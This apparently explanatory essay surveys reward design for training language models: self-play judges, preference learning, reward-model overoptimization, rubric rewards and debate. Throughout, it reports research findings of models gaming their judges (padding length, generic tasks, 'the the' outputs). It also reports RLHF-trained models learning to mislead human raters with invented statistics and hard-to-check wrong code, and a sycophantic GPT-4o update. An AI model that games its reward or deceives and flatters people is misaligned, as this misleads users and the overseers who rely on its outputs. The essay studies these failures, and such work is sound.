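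The spy has an incentive to bluff because it earns more when it fills the gap in its report with something plausible, and the same model plays both spy and civilian. Civilians have the full report when they vote, so they may catch an invention, but a confident guess that happens to fit would pass. Writers and voters could also settle on a private sign that the writer has read the full report, much as the copies in Deal or No Deal settled on reversed lists. Wang and colleagues' human rankings suggest that nothing so drastic happened to the stories in 100 rounds of training.

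Voting could fail to penalize a false claim, as the letters about the dentist show. Suppose the four civilians know that the friend hates the drill, but the spy doesn't. Reply B mentions the drill and reply A doesn't, so the voters would probably suspect that the spy wrote A. They would count the false claim about tooth loss against B only if they took it as a sign of missing information.

The hidden spy still gives voters a question with a known answer, which ordinary judging lacks. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, SpyRL raised accuracy from 68.2% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached only 71.6% without a spy and 72.3% when the voters were not trained. Checking the voters against a known answer seems to keep the reward useful as training continues, at least in mathematics.

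### How the judge comes back

Liao and colleagues expected that self-play on real-world tasks would need learned evaluators, because those tasks, unlike Deal or No Deal, have no built-in point system. Two later projects support this expectation.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model play both a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them. The Solver gains from a high score and the Challenger from a low one, so the game starts out zero-sum. But the score comes from a reward model, so the rules alone don't determine the winner. With one reward model, the Solver began answering most requests in Python, whether or not anyone had asked for a program.

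To remedy this, the researchers added a second judge. The starting model gave each exchange up to seven points for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and both players received these points, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The researchers tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with the starting model's. Self-play won 40.6% of these comparisons, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts (40.9%). The starting model would win a third of the time against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses. When the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was trained further through self-play, its win rate rose to 43.1% with the second judge and fell to 40.0% without it. Kuba and colleagues concluded that, where no checkable answer exists, the reward model's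 judgment limits how good the trained model can get.

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, made the judge part of the design. Their Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task about it, such as a summary or a plan. The Solver has to search for the information, because it never sees the article. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the article, writes a rubric of three to five criteria, and marks the answer as passing or failing each one. The Solver's main reward is the share of criteria it passes, while the Challenger's is highest when the Solver passes half:

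difficulty reward = 1 − |Solver's average score − 0.5| ÷ 0.5

The Challenger gets a reward of 1 when the Solver averages 0.5 on a task. The reward drops to 0.5 when the Solver averages 0.75, and to zero when the Solver always or never solves the task. After three rounds, the models did about as well on eight open-ended tests as models trained on roughly 9,000 prompts from existing collections.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 8B | OLMo-3, 7B |
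|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 37.7 | 30.7 |
| Collected prompts | 33.4 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
| SCOPE | 34.8 | 43.1 | 38.5 |

Self-play mattered here as a source of tasks. Qwen3 gained 3.4 points over the second and third rounds when the Challenger kept learning, but only 0.8 when the Challenger was frozen after the first round, because the tasks had become too easy.

Both players learned to exploit the judge. The judge tended to favour long answers, so the Solver shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers. Without a length penalty, Qwen3's average fell to 32.8, well below the untrained model. The Challenger could earn its reward with generic tasks unrelated to the article, and without a check against these, the average ended at 37.4. The judge's rubrics mattered more than its marking. Changing the size of the model that marked the answers moved the average by at most 0.7 points,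 but having a model half the size write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8. The smaller model often left the article's specific facts out of its rubrics, so any answer on the right topic could pass.

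## The view that the score should be learned from people's preferences

Supporters of preference learning show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a network to predict the choice. Nobody has to define quality in advance, which helps because people often can't explain what they like. By contrast, the judge in SCOPE needed written criteria, and training worked less well when a weaker model wrote them.

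Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they could pick the best of several. Karpathy (2024) gives this example in *RLHF is just barely RL*, although he is a critic of the method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training on preferences. Lambert's RLHF Book similarly traces the method's origin to problems that are hard to specify because people can't put their preferences into words.

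### From choices to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next token, and add one that outputs a single number. The new network then has to learn scores that fit the raters' choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

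This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores.

| A's lead over B | Chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

For each comparison, the training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the answer people chose. If that probability was 73%, the penalty is 0.31. If it was 27%, the penalty is 1.31, and the program makes a larger correction. After thousands of comparisons, the network can score answers that nobody has rated. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not affect it.

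The policy then trains with this score as its reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The same kind of network can learn from other human data, such as how much a message changes a listener's belief.

Suppose 73 out of 100 raters prefer reply B, the warm dentist letter that contains a false claim about tooth loss. A reward model that fits their votes exactly will score B one point above A. The 27 who chose A may include everyone who spotted the false claim, but the reward model is trained only on the votes. If A and B were the only replies in a group, training would reinforce B just as strongly if only 52 raters had preferred it.

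### Summaries, then everything else

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the 2020 project that showed how well a score learned from people's preferences could work. About 80 contractors compared short summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier project, raters had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average. This time OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers.

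A model trained on the learned score with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, outperformed one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the ones people had written for their own posts 70% of the time. Raters tended to like longer summaries, so the models drifted to the maximum length allowed, and the figure fell to 65% after the researchers controlled for length. People also preferred summaries from models trained on the learned score to summaries from models trained on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap.

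Summaries by Reddit users are not a very high standard, and raters gave the model's summaries a perfect overall mark only 45% of the time. But with length controlled for, raters scored the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of news articles above the human-written references, even though the model had trained on preferences only for Reddit posts.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over GPT-3, which was the same size but lacked this training. They even preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

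The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models on data from some of the contractors and tested them on the others. The models predicted the new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on, so much of what they learned wasn't specific to individual contractors. Still, the raters disagreed on roughly a quarter of pairs, and a single score can't match both preferences when raters disagree.

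### Would it have worked for Go?

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned by trying to win. Karpathy imagines training it on preferences instead. Developers would show people two board positions, ask which they liked better, collect perhaps 100,000 answers, and train a reward model to imitate this "vibe check". AlphaGo would then play for positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy thinks AlphaGo would never have become strong this way, for two reasons.

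Karpathy sees two problems with training AlphaGo on a reward model learned from people's ratings of positions. People can misjudge who is winning. Much worse, in his view, AlphaGo would find positions unlike any that people had rated, and the reward model would wrongly give some of them very high scores. Similarly, a language model may start answering many prompts with text such as "The the the the the the" because the reward model, for some reason, scores it highly. Developers can add such answers to the training data as bad examples, but the language model finds new ones. Karpathy concludes that developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. DeepSeek's researchers used their preference reward only at the end of training for much the same reason.

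The comparison with Go is less convincing for tone and taste. A Go position is won or lost whatever people think of it, but it is hard to see how a condolence letter could be warm if no reader found it so. For qualities like warmth, people's judgement may be the very thing the score should measure. Lambert defends this view in *Lecture 9*, arguing that style is a real source of value and that a model people enjoy using more is better for them whatever its benchmark scores. The RLHF Book compares two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. Both suggest practice and rest, but one tells the person to "stop overthinking it" and the other starts by acknowledging the stress. If nearly everyone who panics prefers the second reply, that seems enough to call it better.

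That answers Karpathy's first reason but not his second. Nobody prefers "The the the", but the policy trains against a network that imitates people's preferences, and that network can still score such text highly. It also matters whose preferences the network imitates. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters hadn't written the prompts and might misread what the users wanted. With the dentist letters, the friend's opinion should presumably count for more than a contractor's.

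The answers people choose in a quick vote may also differ from the ones they want in regular use. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. According to Lambert, this version gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis and came second. The version Meta released had a more reasonable tone and later ranked far lower.

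Developers still use the method where it works well. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book calls it a crucial tool, used alongside verifiable rewards and largely for style. Karpathy has since become suspicious of reward functions in general, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, so his objection isn't simply an argument for going back to rules.

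### How far to push a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

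The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score, which counted as true quality in this experiment, rose at first and then fell.

The simplest case is best-of-*n* sampling, where the policy writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest learned score. Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the results:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, that divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

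| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

With these values, choosing from 22,000 answers would give a worse result than choosing from 150, even though the learned score would be higher. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*, but the result rises and falls in a similar way.

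Random error in the reward model probably can't explain the fall in true quality. If each learned score were the true score plus independent noise, the highest-scoring answer would sometimes win because of noise, so true quality would rise less than the learned score. But under fairly ordinary assumptions about the noise, true quality would never fall. The policy is more likely finding kinds of answers that the reward model consistently overrates, which is Karpathy's second reason.

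Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and didn't produce higher true quality at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

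Their stand-in for people was also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. But OpenAI had already seen the reversal with human raters in the summarisation project. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones, and optimising further for predicted reward made them worse. When a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, an over-optimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

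The problem remains even without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

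### Wrong answers that look right

Anyone can reject the gymnastics summary, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for errors that people would accept. One model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs. Both tasks had known answers, but the researchers did not use them in the training reward.

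For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten minutes per program, with bonuses for being right. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong answer.

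| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained model had become better at inventing statistics, quoting the passage selectively and keeping a false argument consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues trained on the known answers instead, correctness rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

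These were small models, and people with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors. Training on preferences can also make a model more truthful. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on preferences probably improves truthfulness when raters can check the claims and rewards bluffing when they can't. A rater who doesn't know how many people lose a tooth after two years couldn't check reply B.

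### The GPT-4o update

The over-agreeable GPT-4o that praised a self-declared prophet was a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they had probably made the shift worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolated the ratings, so exactly how much they contributed is unknown. Lambert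 guesses that reinforcement learning favours whichever part of the reward is easiest to raise.

More preference data didn't reveal the problem. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. It trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

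Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a modest bias among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In the ideal case, training against a learned score, with a penalty for drift, changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × score)

The strength is higher when the penalty for drift is weaker. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer agreement to correction 73% of the time. The reward model then gives agreeing answers one extra point. At a strength of 1, the trained model agrees 54% of the time. This rises to 76% at a strength of 2 and 90% at 3, so the trained model can end up more one-sided than the raters were. A model that almost never agreed at first would change much less under mild training, because it would have few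 agreeing answers to reinforce.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and these gaps shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example, that means subtracting the one extra point. A developer could do this only after identifying agreement as the fault and finding a way to detect it, which brings back some of the work of defining quality that learning from preferences was supposed to avoid.

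## The view that a judge model should score against written criteria

Supporters of written criteria think developers should define quality before training starts. A developer lists what a good answer should contain, and a judge model scores every answer against the list. Anyone can then read what earns the reward. A developer who dislikes the result can edit a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons between answers, and the judge can score far more answers than people could read. It can also check things that code can't, such as whether a letter blames a friend for a missed dentist appointment.

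### From a constitution to a rubric

In 2022, Anthropic tried an early form of this called Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, or constitution, and had a language model use them to choose the better answer from each pair. Those choices replaced human comparisons about harmfulness in the reward model's training data. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, explains that written criteria appeal to safety teams because these teams often change their rules and, with ordinary preference training, would have to revise or re-collect the data each time.

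A constitution applies the same general principles to every prompt, whereas a rubric (the term comes from education) can be written for a single prompt, as in SCOPE. In the most detailed kind of rubric described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), each criterion is a yes-or-no question. According to Lambert, rubrics became popular in late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted something close to a verifiable reward for prompts without a clear right answer.

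### How the judge marks an answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. Before training, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. The researchers asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question and got 7.5 on average. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a judge without medical knowledge could apply it. The stronger model also gave each criterion one of four labels, which the researchers converted into weights.

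| Label | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | The answer is invalid without it | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning or completeness | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake that the answer should avoid | 0.9 |

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The rubric has two essential criteria, the right formula and the dose of about 150. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the use of the patient's data. There is also an optional criterion about interpreting one of the blood values and a pitfall about overcorrection.

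During training, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judges them. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates the score:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Avoiding a pitfall counts as meeting it. With 7.5 criteria and 16 answers, the judge has to make about 120 decisions per prompt.

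A weighted sum can give a dangerous answer too high a score. Suppose an answer recommends the full 780 milliequivalents. It misses the right dose, the reason for a partial dose and the pitfall, but with a lenient judge it could meet the other four criteria and score 2.7 ÷ 5.3 = 0.51. An answer that lacks an "essential" item is supposed to be invalid, but the formula only deducts that item's share of the score.

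In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. A sensible judge could give the answer with the dangerous dose a 2. This version doesn't require anyone to choose weights, but it loses some of the transparency that made written criteria attractive, because no one can see how the judge weighed them.

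### Marking the two letters

A rubric for the letter about the dentist might have four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the friend to book a check-up | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Doesn't blame the friend for the delay | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offers practical help, such as coming along | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids false claims | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Reply A scores 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 and Reply B scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. A one-line written criterion lowers B's score for its claim about tooth loss, which the length, content and overlap rules couldn't do.

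That line works only if the judge identifies the claim as false. Otherwise, B gets all eight points and wins. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a policy trains against a judge with such weaknesses. As with the rules, changing the weights can also reverse the result. B would win by 8 to 7 if the offer to come along were worth 3 points.

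*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead gives faults a negative weight and divides by the positive weights alone. A would then score 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 and B would score (6 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.67. This makes no difference to group-relative training if the criteria and the sizes of the weights stay the same, because it shifts and rescales every answer's score by the same amounts, and the advantage formula removes both changes.

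### How much the criteria add

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and their science models on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions. They mainly compared these models with a policy trained using a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the final version of the paper, for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, they report that their best rubric method beat these ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain on a score of 20 would bring it to 26.2.

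The implicit version did best overall. Both versions with criteria tailored to each prompt did better than one that used a fixed list of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful).

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of where the gain came from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric methods in this table used a single overall rating.

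| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Machine-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Machine-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain rating and the best method, and turning that answer into criteria accounts for the other 4.2. The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than a judge with a reference answer, but that gap is only 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

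In another set of runs, policies scored 37.2% with or without the pitfalls and 38.8% without the labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the extra detail seems to have helped, although the weighting didn't. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. Someone writing a rubric for the dentist letter, for example, would be unlikely to warn against invented statistics about tooth loss. A general criterion against false claims avoids the need to predict specific mistakes, but the judge then has to find them.

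GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of the gain there may come from learning what this particular judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem because the questions have an answer key.

Rubrics helped the weaker judge more. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was the judge, the trained policy scored 22.0% with plain ratings and 26.7% with rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores were 25.3% and 27.9%. Training with the Qwen judge and rubrics therefore produced a higher score than training with GPT-4o-mini and plain ratings. Qwen is also cheaper to run, which matters when training needs a mark for every answer.

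### One answer at a time, or two together

A judge may find it easier to pick the kinder of two letters than to decide whether one letter deserves a 6 or a 7. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) therefore have the judge compare pairs of answers. They give it a general guide to writing criteria instead of a rubric written in advance for each prompt. The judge lists the main differences between the two answers and writes weighted criteria about them. For each criterion, it scores one answer against the other from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average.

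For the two letters, the judge would probably ignore the advice to book a check-up, because both contain it. Suppose it writes two criteria, practical support with a weight of 1 and accuracy with a weight of 2. If B gets 2 for support and −2 for accuracy, its score against A is (1 × 2 − 2 × 2) ÷ 3 = −0.67, so A wins.

The training program picks one answer at random from each group of 16, and the judge compares the other 15 with it. This takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. However, the judge writes new criteria for each pair, so two answers in the same group can be rewarded under different criteria.

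Jia and colleagues first checked how often the judge picked the better answer on four existing tests. It averaged 89.4% when it compared answers in pairs and 86.1% when it scored them separately. Skipping the list of differences lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. With an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the system averaged 82.6%, against 77.6% for a reward model trained from the same model on 26 million preference pairs. That is impressive for a method whose standards are a page of editable text, though the researchers still used human preferences to refine the general guide, testing versions of it on about 2,000 pairs that people had labelled.

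They then trained the same policy with three different rewards. The table shows the average of five tests and two of the individual results.

| Reward | Average | Judgemark | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 68.4 | 43.8 | 82.2 |
| Criteria, one answer at a time | 69.4 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
| Criteria, pairs | 71.3 | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Most of the improvement over the reward model came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model *grades* creative writing. The reward model scored slightly higher on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The other gains were in following instructions and, by a very small margin, answering factual questions. The average improvement is therefore weaker evidence of better conversation than it seems.

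*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for scoring each answer separately, because a program can use two answers' scores to work out which is better but can't work out the scores from a preference. If both letters contained the false claim, a comparison would give them 0 for accuracy, the same as if neither did. This doesn't hurt group-relative training, but it hides the shared error from a developer who wants to know what the policy still gets wrong.

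### A bank of ten thousand rubrics

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics for a model called Rubicon. People wrote some of the rubrics, language models wrote others, and the two wrote some together. A rubric could apply to one prompt, a type of task or a whole dataset. The researchers usually wrote the criteria first, then found or created prompts to suit them. They also dropped prompts on which the starting model scored very high or very low.

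After training on only slightly more than 5,000 examples, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved its average score from 65.3 to 70.5 across seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 68.1. The largest gain was again on Judgemark, at 13 points. The average gain on the other six tests was 3.9 points.

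Huang and colleagues found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, so they tested each set before using it. Some sets also conflicted. Training on strict instructions made the model less creative, and training on creativity and empathy made it worse at following instructions. They reduced the conflict by training on strict instructions first and on creative and social tasks afterwards, but the final model still lost 1.9 points on one instruction-following test.

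They also used scoring rules other than a weighted sum. Under a veto, failing one critical criterion cancels the marks for all the others, so the answer with the dangerous bicarbonate dose would score 0 instead of 0.51. Another rule gives diminishing rewards for improving on a criterion that the answer already meets well, which would stop a letter from making up for poor advice with ever more sympathy. To counter reward hacking, the researchers read answers with suspiciously high scores, wrote a rubric describing the tricks, and used it as a veto.

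Written criteria can describe a style closely. One Rubicon rubric specifies short, plain sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and the judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5. When asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the trained model replied with a story called "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back". The model had never climbed a mountain, but the rubric rewarded writing that felt authentic and had no criterion for whether the story was true.

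### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. If each took five minutes, the total would be 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one doctor. Most of the criteria are useful only for the conversation they were written for. This is a lot of work for a test, and writing criteria for training would take much more, because training may need tens of thousands of prompts.

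*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Medical prompts make up 27.1% of the set and average more than 30 criteria each, or roughly 900,000 medical criteria in total. At five minutes per criterion, people would need about 75,000 hours to write them.

First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read the prompt and a sample answer and draft criteria. The sample keeps the criteria close to what real answers look like. A model then merges the drafts and removes duplicates. Finally, it compares two excellent answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. Without this last step, strong policies would soon pass every criterion, leaving no difference in scores to learn from. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, earned only about 60% of the available marks on the finished rubrics.

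Better criteria can make training much more effective. Li, Zhao and colleagues took the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, rewrote the rubrics with their own process and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench after training with the original rubrics and 62.1 after training with the new ones. In their experiments with the whole collection, the benefit depended on the task.

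| Training of the 14B model | HealthBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 36.0 |
| Imitating answers with high rubric scores | 44.4 | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on rubric scores | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 70.4 |

The final model beat GPT-5's score of 67.2 on HealthBench. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so training on medical rubrics is close to training for the test. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are fixed, the same model scored 58.5, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5. In creative writing, reinforcement learning alone did slightly worse than imitating good answers. Rubrics may therefore be more useful there for choosing examples to imitate than as a reward, at least until the model has learned from those examples.

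Machine-written criteria also tend to be lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on the safety of AI agents, compared rubrics from three models with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The scoring patterns were broadly similar, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter.

The HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that an expert may only need to write or approve one good answer and let a model write the criteria, since criteria based on a reference answer did at least as well as physicians' own. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* instead takes the expertise from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and the judge can see material from them that the policy can't. The trained model also improved on four reasoning tests unrelated to those documents. This approach could work well for chemistry, but it is less clear which documents would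 help a model learn to write to a nervous friend.

A finished rubric may still need adjusting during training. For example, *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human-assigned weights as the final goal but shifts the training emphasis to criteria that the policy can currently learn from.

### What AI companies do with rubrics

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained a model that it released. This is stronger evidence that companies use the method than the projects above, which involved researchers at Alibaba, Ant Group and the carmaker Li Auto, because a research paper shows only that a company has tested a method. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers using written criteria. Core criteria described the values Moonshot wanted in an assistant, and *How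 Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) lists clarity and relevance among them. Prescriptive criteria were meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

Kimi K2 first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept training it as a judge on prompts with verifiable rewards, hoping that better judgment on these tasks would carry over to tasks without verifiable rewards. Moonshot credits the whole process with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but its report doesn't compare Kimi K2 with a version trained without the criteria.

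Using one model as both policy and judge saves the cost of an outside judge. Judge models are known to favour their own writing, but that matters less here because all the answers come from the same model. It is more worrying that the policy and the judge have the same gaps in knowledge. If Kimi K2 had wrongly learned that most people lose a tooth after two years without a check-up, it could write the claim as the policy and approve it as the judge.

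Moonshot used this judge for only part of the scoring. Code checked requirements such as length, a judge model handled instructions that needed interpretation, and a further check looked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Other projects divide the scoring similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for most criteria, and a program scores the checkable ones. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write research reports, takes half of the reward from a rubric, 20% each from format and citations, and 10% from the use of search.

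Kimi K2's written criteria were also not strictly binding. Moonshot could mark some of them as mandatory, but the judge model could still weigh even those against its own prior judgment. A reader of the full list would therefore know what Moonshot had asked the judge to consider, but not exactly what had earned the reward.

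## The view that two models should argue before a judge

If the judge believes the invented statistic about tooth loss in reply B, the warm letter, a written criterion against false claims won't lower that reply's score. Supporters of debate would reward a second model for pointing out the false statistic. The judge would then only have to decide whether the objection is correct, which ought to be easier than finding the mistake.

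In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models argue before a judge when AI systems know more than the people supervising them. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, but they may miss subtle flaws. A model could point out a flaw, but its objection might also be wrong, so another model should be able to attack the objection, and so on until the argument reaches something a person can judge.

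### Why a lie should lose

In the basic game, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, but both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a model trained to win will do best by telling the truth and having evidence ready to support it. Users would see only the opening answer, since the debate is only needed during training.

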